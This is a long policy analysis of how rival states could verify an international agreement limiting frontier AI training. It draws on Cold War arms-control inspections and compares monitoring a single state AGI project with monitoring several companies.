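A government that discovers a violation may still have to persuade its allies, its legislature or the other parties to the agreement. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time opponent of germ weapons, to examine its evidence. He doubted the evidence, much of which came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. American agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that later proved unfounded. In 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation that tainted meat had caused the outbreak.

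He changed his mind after Russia let him lead a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. He published these findings in 1994, fifteen years after the accident. The accusation had been right, but a well-informed sceptic accepted it only after seeing evidence from inside the country.

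The American accusation against Iraq in 2002 was wrong. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found the intelligence agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis and the agencies' failure to make clear how much they were assuming. It found no sign that they had distorted the evidence. According to RFE/RL (2005), the commission found that analysts had assumed Saddam Hussein was still pursuing these weapons and had interpreted the little evidence they had accordingly. This assumption led them to accept bad evidence. Analysts had made the opposite mistake in 1949, when an assumption led them to dismiss good evidence.

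The agencies had recorded some of their doubts in their October 2002 estimate, writing that "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's programmes (quoted in The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*). But the commission found that the president's daily briefings overstated the case through attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data. A reader could easily have thought that several independent sources agreed.

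In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council with satellite photographs and intercepted conversations. He also described mobile germ-weapons laboratories, largely on the word of an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts had not questioned themselves. Curveball later admitted that he had made the story up. Pasechnik had been a defector too, and telling an honest defector from a liar required access to the source, which most of Powell's audience did not have. France, Germany and Russia wanted inspections to continue, and the United States and Britain went to war without the further resolution they had sought.

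A country that can't examine the evidence has to judge the accuser instead. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the chance of a secret site from 10% to 64%, because analysts would raise one 80% of the time when a site existed and only 5% of the time when it didn't. Suppose a third country thinks the accuser would make the charge 40% of the time when no site exists, because it has been wrong before or wants a confrontation. For that country, the probability becomes

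(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.08 ÷ 0.44, or about 18%.

The accuser and its audience could reason equally well and still disagree about whether to act.

Evidence that anyone can check avoids much of this problem. In 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar from a Swedish company that sold satellite images, and it appeared to confirm the American charge (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987). Commercial images could also show the reference site to the world. But proof of an undeclared training run would more likely come from an informant or a hacked computer, and publishing it could expose the source.

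## Whether a single state project is easier to monitor than several companies

Governments ran all the secret programmes described so far, but companies do most frontier AI work today. If a government merged that work into one national project, a rival would have fewer places to watch, but it would also lose much of the information that companies routinely reveal.

### Why one project might be easier to watch

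A government that pools its chips can put them in a few very large data centres, which are easier to find than many small ones. One authority then answers for all of them, so an inspector who asks why a site was busy won't be sent back and forth between a cloud provider and its tenant.

A government that runs the only project would also directly control the training runs it has promised to declare, so it should know what it is training. Under the reference agreement, a government with private laboratories promises that companies it doesn't run will declare their training runs, and those companies may deceive it.

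Chips outside the project would also be easier to police. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the US government might use the Defense Production Act to take control of the necessary computing resources. This could effectively ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the legal basis is contested. If the monopoly held, any large cluster outside the project would be suspicious in itself.

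A government can gather chips in fewer places and restrict the rest without owning them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would do both while letting companies keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Scher and colleagues would convert existing data centres of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities and move clusters of under 1,000 into shared monitored facilities. State ownership would add only a single authority and direct control.

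### Why it might be harder

Companies produce evidence because they have to deal with outsiders, including shareholders, permitting authorities, landlords, auditors, customers and competitors who hire away their staff. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

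Company accounts also help outsiders correct their estimates. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and analysts estimate how much of that share belongs to each one. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share in 2025 from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its investment budget on Nvidia chips, which seemed unlikely during an AI boom. Outsiders could not check their estimates this way for a project with a classified budget, because it would publish no accounts.

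A state project could also put its data centres on military land, behind guarded fences and under closed airspace. AI Frontiers describes the security that an American project might need: sealed buildings with thick concrete walls, some underground, computers cut off from outside networks, and laboratories whose staff know little about the other laboratories' work. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that only small groups working directly on the frontier models would need the strictest protection. Other staff could live more normally but would know less.

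A rival would probably notice the start of a state project if several hundred well-known researchers left their companies within a few months and stopped publishing. Background checks would also leave many knowledgeable people outside the project, since nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China, by one count cited in AI Frontiers. After the initial hiring, though, few people would leave for competitors and take news of the work with them.

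A state can also spend far more on deception than a company can. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. A state can disguise its purchases and imprison employees who talk.

Rivals may also see the merger as a bid for dominance, and a government that expects sabotage has more reason to keep foreigners out of its project. A hostile inspector could do more damage in the one building that holds a country's best model than in one of five competing laboratories.

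### The same million chips, held two ways

Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents for frontier AI. In the first case, five companies hold 200,000 each, at a total of forty sites of 25,000. In the second, a state project holds them all at eight sites of 125,000. A million is a modest number. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory alone used about that many at the end of 2025, and that the five leading American developers together used about six million.

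A company site would draw about 33 megawatts and a state site about 163. Satellites should be able to find both, but the smaller company sites are easier to miss. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips yet have no obvious cooling fans outside.

If a rival has an independent 90% chance of finding each site, it will find all eight state sites 43% of the time, but all forty company sites only 1.5% of the time. On average, however, it will miss 100,000 chips in either case. The chips missed at state sites are more dangerous, because one state site can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, while one company site needs 116. If concealment on military land cuts the chance of finding each state site to 70%, the rival will miss 300,000 chips on average and find all eight sites only 6% of the time.

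Epoch AI's chip estimates give some support to the case for consolidation. Its 90% range for SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. For Meta's laboratory, the range is 606,000 to 1.64 million, and the gap between those two figures is larger than the central estimate. Epoch AI attributes the wide range to uncertainty about how Meta divides its chips between the laboratory and other uses. SpaceXAI's figure is probably firmer because much of its computing is in a few huge, well-documented data centres. A state project with its own dedicated sites might be just as easy to count if the state let people document them. Otherwise, analysts would depend on satellite estimates of power, which give only a rough chip count.

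Companies' training is hidden by the work their chips do answering customers' questions, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A state project with few users would have fewer reasons other than training to keep its chips busy. In the earlier example, thermal images of a busy site raised the probability of an undeclared run only from 10% to 11%, because the chips would be busy 80% of the time anyway. If a state project's chips were busy only 40% of the time when not training, the same images would raise the probability from 10% to 20%. But the state could run pointless calculations to keep the chips hot when they weren't training. It could also keep the finished model to itself, whereas a company usually has to release its model to make money from it, which lets outsiders test it.

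A single order from a country's leadership could open all eight state sites to inspection, while five companies might each challenge such an order in court. But when companies do the training, their government can check them independently by demanding records and passing the relevant parts to the other party. It loses that independence when it does the training itself. Competing companies also have the knowledge and motive to expose one another.

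If a company breaks the agreement, its government can claim that it didn't know, and a rival would struggle to prove otherwise. That claim can make it easier to return to compliance, because the government can punish the company without admitting bad faith. If a state project breaks the agreement, the government is clearly responsible. But accusing the project means accusing the government of lying, so a rival would probably want stronger evidence before making the accusation.

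| Task | Five companies, forty sites | One state project, eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sites | Likely to miss a few small ones | Easier in the open, harder on military land |
| Counting chips | Accounts and sales data help, but shared use blurs the total | Easy if the state documents its sites, rough if it doesn't |
| Learning the workload | Customer traffic hides training, but products reveal results | Less customer traffic, but no need to release anything |
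| Compelling disclosure | The government can check the companies | One order is enough, but nobody can force the state to give it |
| Assigning blame | The government can blame a company | Clear, but a graver accusation |

An open state project would be easier to monitor than the companies on most of these tasks, but a concealed one would be harder to monitor on all but the last. Whether the state declares its sites therefore matters more than the number of developers, and that decision depends partly on how much the state fears its rivals.

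### Racing and the ability to pause

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how centralising Western AI development would affect competition in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. Forethought thinks this benefit might be small, because regulation could also slow several companies and competition sometimes pushes companies to make their systems safer.

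The effect on the American lead over China is less clear. Pooling Western compute might lengthen the lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken. But China might pool its own compute in response, or try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also cancel the gain in speed. Even if the lead grew, a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time.

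Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it calls the question very unclear. It accepts that China might lack the chips to speed up much, in which case centralising could reduce racing. Forethought discusses incentives but says little about whether either country could monitor the other. This matters to its argument because a government will only use a lead to slow down if it knows how long the lead is. If an American merger led China to hide its work, the US government might be two years ahead and still not dare to pause.

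Advocates of centralisation reply that fewer developers mean fewer chances of a disaster. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case while conceding that government control could lead to a race with China.

Forethought has also published a more favourable note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes a project run by the United States and eight allies. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the resulting monopoly would let the project pause for a few months at a time. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. Nine governments would know about the sites, so the United States would find it harder to hide a training run from its allies. China would not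 be a founder but could join later, and until it did, it would have to rely on the allies' word.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining an allied project with an international agency that monitors each state's rules for frontier AI. States without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This would give outsiders some assurance that doesn't depend on the project's honesty, but the threat of losing imports would be weak against a state that makes enough chips of its own.

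Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise and asks how to make a centralised American project safer. The project could set one standard for when to stop, with no competitor to undercut it, and any member of the technical staff could halt a run. If the project paused because of a grave danger, the United States would tell China and ideally provide verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused the alarm. A separate team, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, would develop verification technology under lighter security so that its members could work with foreigners. Another office would assess China's progress independently of the people building the model, who might exaggerate it to justify going faster.

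Most of these features restrain the project from inside, where a rival can't see them. Showing China the evidence for a pause would reassure it more, but that evidence would probably include test results, which the US government has been especially ready to classify. A government can also stop a laboratory's work without owning the laboratory, as the forced suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

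### Whether a state's chip purchases leave a trail

Outsiders could find a state project much more easily if, as Scher and colleagues expect, even classified programmes buy their chips through traceable channels. The treaty's drafters would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server manufacturers such as Dell and Lenovo.

Records of chip production probably exist. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. It concludes that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because the factory would be too large and complex. An American state project would also depend on TSMC in Taiwan, whose records the US government does not control.

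Existing records help only if they name the real user and the verifier can see them. Scher and colleagues would give each country's own authorities the complete records and let foreign inspectors check limited samples. This is reasonable when the authorities want to catch a company, but in a state project those authorities may be helping to hide the purchases.

Suppose a government disguises ten chip purchases among 1,000 records, and inspectors examine 5% of the records closely enough to recognise a disguised purchase. They have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If the government buys the same chips in two large orders, the chance falls to about 10%. If it removes the records, no sample will reveal the purchases. Inspectors would have to compare total sales with total factory output, which requires access to the factories.

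A state that makes its own chips can control the factory, the seller and the buyer. Epoch AI counts all of Huawei's AI chips in a single total for Chinese customers, which doesn't show who bought them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, or something similar, to learn how China uses its compute. Such a scheme can work when an American company sells the chips, but Huawei would have little reason to tell Washington about a customer that Beijing wanted to hide.

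For now, China's limited production reduces this problem. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei's output increased a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's. But if Nvidia sold 30 million H100-equivalents in a year, 1% would be 300,000, enough for three reference sites.

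Data centres that use less efficient chips are also easier to see from above. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. At that efficiency, the reference site would need about 210 megawatts of computing equipment instead of 100, and roughly twice the cooling. So a state that switches to domestic chips leaves fewer foreign sales records but needs larger buildings and more power, at least until its chips improve.

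### Three kinds of national project

If a national project takes in all of a country's frontier compute, a rival knows that any large AI site there probably belongs to the project. The takeover would be hard to hide, because well-known companies would stop developing their own frontier models. Outsiders would also start with a fairly good count of the companies' chips, but it would quickly go out of date. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a rival would need regular declarations of new chips.

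If the project runs alongside private companies, the companies continue to publish accounts and release models, which gives a rival some idea of what the country's engineers can do with a given amount of compute. But the rival has to watch both the project and the companies, because the state can buy chips in a growing market without standing out and can borrow a private data centre for the few weeks that a large training run takes.

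A secret project inside a visible industry is the hardest of the three to monitor. A government could rent part of a commercial data centre under a classified contract. Epoch AI estimates that a single building at the Stargate site in Texas draws about 147 megawatts, slightly more than the whole reference site. It also says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, because rental arrangements are often secret. The missing chips would not be noticeable in a company's total either, because the range of Epoch AI's estimate for each of the five developers is larger than the whole reference site.

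The project's power use would also have an innocent explanation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) studies how someone violating an agreement might hide chips behind the electricity meter of a larger power user, and finds that some sites could conceal about 20,000 chips drawing 30 megawatts. It considers hosts that use more than five times as much power as the hidden chips. At that ratio, hiding the whole reference site would require a host drawing more than 650 megawatts. Splitting the chips into groups of 16 would make each group harder to notice, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would then need about 130 hosts, and each host would add people who know about the hidden chips.

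The study does not count data centres as possible hosts, because it assumes a treaty would already cover them. That assumption fails if verifiers accept a company's account of its own sites while the state is secretly using one of them. The Soviet germ-weapons programme similarly used civilian work as cover, although most work at a commercial data centre really would be civilian.

With the other two kinds of project, a rival knows that the project exists and has to work out what it is doing. With this kind, the rival could find every building and count every chip correctly, but still attribute them all to the company. In the earlier example, an unsuccessful search cut the estimated chance of a secret site from 10% to 2%. If a hidden project looks no more suspicious than an ordinary data centre, finding nothing should leave the estimate at 10%. To rule out such a project, inspectors would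 need access to government data centres and large commercial ones, including those of companies with no government contracts.

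## How Cold War arms control moved from satellites to inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union refused for decades to let each other's inspectors near secret military sites. In 1961 Soviet officials said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies". By July 1988 American inspectors were living beside a plant that built Soviet nuclear missiles.

### The test-ban talks of 1963

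The Soviet Union first offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States was asking for 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in 1961 and revived it in December 1962, apparently because of a misunderstanding. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official American history, says that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets thought Dean would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had suggested eight to ten, only two of them in areas without earthquakes. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the lower figure, and Kennedy had to correct him.

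In February 1963, the United States lowered its demand to seven on-site inspections, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three. The American government argued that a state could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons. But in March, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that advances in seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted. Soviet and American scientists had also suggested using automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told him these could not replace inspections because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

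In July Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of three inspections. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Each side could check the narrower treaty from outside the other's territory. An AI agreement could likewise require states to declare large data centres but not training runs. States could do much of the checking by satellite, but neither would get the warning the reference agreement is meant to provide.

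### What the satellite clauses permitted

In 1972 the two states signed the two main agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. In nearly identical articles of the two agreements, each side promised to use its national technical means (NTM) in keeping with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. Garwin and Sagdeev write in *Verification of Compliance with the ABM Treaty* that these articles set the precedent of openly accepting NTM in a treaty.

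The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices" (Aerospace Corporation, *Interim Agreement*, 2021), so a state that already built submarines under a roof could continue. The American delegation stressed in a unilateral statement that the ban applied to submarines in port or being fitted out, but this statement did not bind Moscow.

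The Interim Agreement limited launchers because satellites could count them. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. These counts left out spare missiles in storage and the number of warheads on each missile. The United States also wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because limits on them would be hard to verify. Moscow refused, so the American delegation dropped the demand and declared that the United States would consider any deployment of such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

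Other disagreements were about definitions. The agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides could not agree on what a heavy missile was, so sharper photographs could not help enforce that rule. They could help enforce the rule against "significantly" enlarging a silo, which both sides agreed meant by more than 10–15%. The two states set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to discuss such questions. They still argued for six years about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, although both agreed that it existed.

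A similar clause in an AI agreement could forbid states from disguising a data centre's cooling equipment or blinding the satellites that photograph it. This would make searches for large sites more reliable. However, an exception for current practices would let a state keep computers underground if they were already there.

### The Stockholm agreement of 1986

The Soviet Union first accepted inspections on its territory that it had no right to refuse in an agreement about troop exercises. The State Department's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) describes talks among 35 states that began in January 1984. Delegates spent the first eighteen months debating whether to adopt declarations or concrete measures. Agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept on-site inspection. The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September, their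 deadline, and finished three days later.

The states promised 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection from the air, the ground or both. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, each requested by a different state (Los Angeles Times, *Europe Security Pact Approved*). Khrushchev had offered the same number in the test-ban talks. Hosts had to invite observers to larger exercises but could keep them away from restricted locations and defence sites (OSCE, *Document of the Stockholm Conference*, 1986).

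So few inspections could not have protected much against a surprise attack. Lundin considers the agreement a breakthrough in principle and adds that the armed forces of several countries, "not only in Moscow", had strongly resisted it. Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, writes in *Verification of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* that the reports on 18 inspections suggest that states wanted to follow the rules, although there were rumours that some had not always kept to their spirit.

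### Washington's retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place" for a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the missiles each side had aimed at targets in and around Europe and Asia. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more comprehensive inspection system than the United States was prepared to adopt.

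American officials now had to think about Soviet inspectors in American factories. The American demands had included challenge inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice. According to Time, some hardliners had seen these demands as a way to make the Soviets reject an agreement. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies opposed the demands because they feared the Soviets would accept. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". In late August American negotiators proposed limiting challenge inspections to a few facilities.

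The Reagan administration said it no longer needed such strict inspections because Moscow had agreed to eliminate these missiles worldwide, which would leave no factories or operating launch sites to inspect. This was reasonable, since under a total ban a single missile is proof of a violation. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave another reason in a speech that December, preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections anytime and anywhere, with no right of refusal, offered hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had hidden no missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in America's interest.

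Nitze thought the treaty could be effective without that guarantee. The Soviet Union might hide some missiles, but it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being noticed. A hidden missile force would therefore lose its military value. This argument is much weaker for AI, because a state could test a secret model in the building where it was trained and start using it within days.

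The episode also shows that the access a government demands to other countries' sites is a poor guide to the access it will allow to its own. If American negotiators asked for free access to Chinese data centres, they would have to offer China the same access to the NSA's.

### What the INF Treaty allowed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors had several different jobs:

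| Inspection | Purpose | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check each side's declared missiles and sites | 114 American and 31 Soviet inspections in 60 days |
| Elimination | Watch the other side destroy its missiles and launchers | 129 American inspection teams in three years |
| Short-notice | Check that missiles had not returned to listed sites | Up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
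| Portal monitoring | Watch what left one missile plant on each side | Up to 30 resident inspectors, day and night, for up to 13 years |

For a short-notice inspection, the host had to get a team of up to ten people to the site within nine hours, and the team could stay for 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) reports that by the time inspections ended in 2001, the Americans had carried out 851 at 133 facilities in the former Soviet Union, and the other side 540 at 31 American facilities. It also reports that the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

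Such inspections would be fast enough for the reference agreement, since a team that arrived within nine hours could reach the reference site on the first day of a 29-day training run. But the INF teams went only to sites on an agreed list, and they looked for objects they could recognise.

### The posts at Votkinsk and Magna

The Soviet Union had assembled its banned SS-20 missiles at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The same plant still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the negotiators built a monitoring system around this 20-centimetre difference.

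American inspectors watched the gates and patrolled the perimeter but could not enter the plant. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and scan it to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened. The Soviets got a similar post at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The Soviet inspectors there at first used a measuring tape and a fixed rod.

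Suppose, as an invented example, that the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and inspectors relied only on their eight openings. They would have a 10% chance of finding a single banned missile hidden in the wrong canister, and a 67% chance of finding at least one if there were ten. Random checks could therefore deter the Soviet Union from rebuilding a whole missile force this way, though not from hiding a single missile, which would have mattered little. Sampling would work less well for training runs, because a single undeclared run might be all that the state needed. The reference site can complete a threshold run in about a month, so inspectors who examined three randomly chosen months of its records each year would have only about a 25% chance of finding that run.

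The Americans wanted to scan every missile with a large X-ray machine called CargoScan. They did not consider their post fully operational without it, but it did not come into use until March 1990, twenty months after the first inspectors arrived. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, equipment and operating procedures. In late February 1990 they raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. The tapes may have worried them because they would hold images of a missile the Soviet Union was still producing.

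On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors asked to scan it, the Soviets refused, and the two sides agreed to keep it under American observation in a building in the inspectors' compound. On 9 March the Soviets announced they were taking it away. They opened the canister for a visual check, but two more missiles left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner, according to the Federation of American Scientists. CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

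The dispute did not end the treaty, partly because inspectors could watch the railcar and look inside the canister instead. A month's delay could be much more serious at a data centre. If a monitoring device at the reference site stayed off during a 29-day dispute, the state could finish a training run before anyone switched the device back on.

### The covers in START I

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991. It limited long-range weapons without banning them, so inspectors had to count the weapons that remained in service. The treaty provided for twelve types of inspection, as well as continuous monitoring at plants that made mobile missiles. Each side could make up to 15 visits a year to check updated data or suspect sites, ten to count warheads on missiles, and three to previously declared sites, according to the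 Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Inspectors could visit a suspect site only if it was on an agreed list.

The warhead counts were an ingenious compromise. Each missile type had a declared number of warheads, and the other side needed to know that a given missile carried no more than that. It did not need to know what the warheads looked like. The State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* sets out the steps:

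1. The inspectors chose a missile, and from then on the host could not remove any warheads from it.
2. The host took off the nose cone, if necessary out of sight, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits.
3. The host could put covers over the warheads and other equipment. The inspectors could look at the covers first and measure the hard ones, to make sure that they would not hide an extra warhead.
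4. The inspectors looked at the covered warheads for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away.
5. If the host said that an object was not a warhead, it had to prove this to the inspectors' satisfaction.

This is a physical version of what Daley calls filterability. The covers concealed the shape of the warheads but not their number, and both sides could inspect the covers. Researchers have since worked on devices that could confirm a warhead is genuine without revealing its design, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applied managed access to a much wider range of sites. The START method worked because inspectors could check compliance by counting a few covered warheads. No cover can hide a training run's methods while letting inspectors count its operations by eye, so a device would have to do the counting, and both sides would have to trust it.

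### Why the two sides changed

One explanation for the change is that weapons became harder to count from above. Satellites can count silos, but they are much less reliable for missiles that move by road or rail, and they cannot show how many warheads are under a nose cone. The terms of the treaties support this explanation. START I allowed permanent monitors only at plants that made mobile missiles, or ones it treated as mobile, and it allowed inspectors to look under nose cones. But the United States was already worried about underground tests in 1963 and mobile missiles in 1972, and it got no inspectors either time. The difficulty of counting weapons explains why states wanted inspections, but not why Moscow began to accept them in 1986.

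Gorbachev's policy explains the timing better. *Verification the Soviet Stance Its Past Present and Future* (Kokeyev, 1990) describes the Soviet position before and after a "dramatic change" that came after 1985, the year Gorbachev took power. The National Security Archive's documents show how political the decisions were. In February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Moscow needed major new initiatives to reach any agreement before Reagan left office, and that the concessions would not affect Soviet security. The next day, the Politburo agreed to negotiate on INF separately from missile defence and long-range weapons. Gorbachev could also overrule generals who, as Coe and Vaynman note, were partly hiding waste.

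Once Gorbachev offered more access than the Americans wanted to give in return, American counterintelligence limited how far the inspections went. An AI agreement could likewise require both governments to change policy, and each would then accept only as much inspection on its own territory as its security agencies would tolerate.

Joint technical work before an agreement seems to have done less to persuade governments to admit inspectors than to help inspections run smoothly. The scientists who proposed black boxes in 1962 agreed with one another, but their governments still disagreed. Daley cites a more successful case, the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For INF, the politicians agreed first, and the engineers then argued about CargoScan for months.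 The START negotiators studied the INF inspections closely and arranged for each side to exhibit its missiles to the other within 240 days of signing. Early trials of monitoring devices for data centres could prevent similar delays, but they probably would not persuade a government that did not want inspectors.

### The wider record of inspection

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also covers test bans and the inspection of civilian nuclear plants. It finds that the strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems did fail, such as when international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including those in Iraq. Like the record of secret programmes, this record omits violations that nobody discovered.

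The study also finds that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before the long-range missiles that mattered more to them, and international inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The study recommends starting with a limited system for verifying AI agreements, with gaps that states could close quickly when they had the political will. It also argues that with enough preparation, including secure ways to check AI chips without exposing their users' data, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that states managed with nuclear weapons. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, so states could conceivably declare the locations of their data centres. But the argument depends on chip technology that did not exist when the study appeared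 in 2023 and that still needs much more work.

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that bilateral treaties in this database rely on states to inspect each other in 95% of cases and on inspectors from an international institution in 4.9%. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases. These inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

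All ten clauses against interfering with NTM, and all seven bans on concealment, are in bilateral treaties. The examples that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name are all between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the pattern may reflect that relationship more than bilateral treaties in general. The figures also don't measure how well the treaties worked.

By this measure the reference agreement is unusual, because two rivals would give much of the work to a joint technical secretariat. Its continuous reports on chip use would resemble the remote monitoring that institutions do, but much of that monitoring has been at civilian nuclear plants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, with continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud services, and inspections when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity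 would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful patron. This would spare governments from having to make an accusation, but a trigger that often gave false alarms would send inspectors into secret sites for no reason.

AI inspectors would probably also face problems that missile inspectors did not. One is pay, since international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Another is that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need to revise their procedures constantly.

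### Counting missiles and interpreting training runs

An American inspector at Votkinsk could settle the main question by measuring a missile stage to within 20 centimetres. A chip or data centre stays the same size whether it is used for a permitted computation or an undeclared training run, so inspectors would have to interpret workload records, and the two sides might disagree about whether several smaller runs were really one large run.

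A missile also had to leave the plant by rail or road, so inspectors could stay outside. Inspectors at a similar post at the reference site could count chips as they arrived on trucks, which would help verify the site's size. But the trained model could leave on a small storage device or never leave at all, so the inspectors would learn little about what the chips had done.

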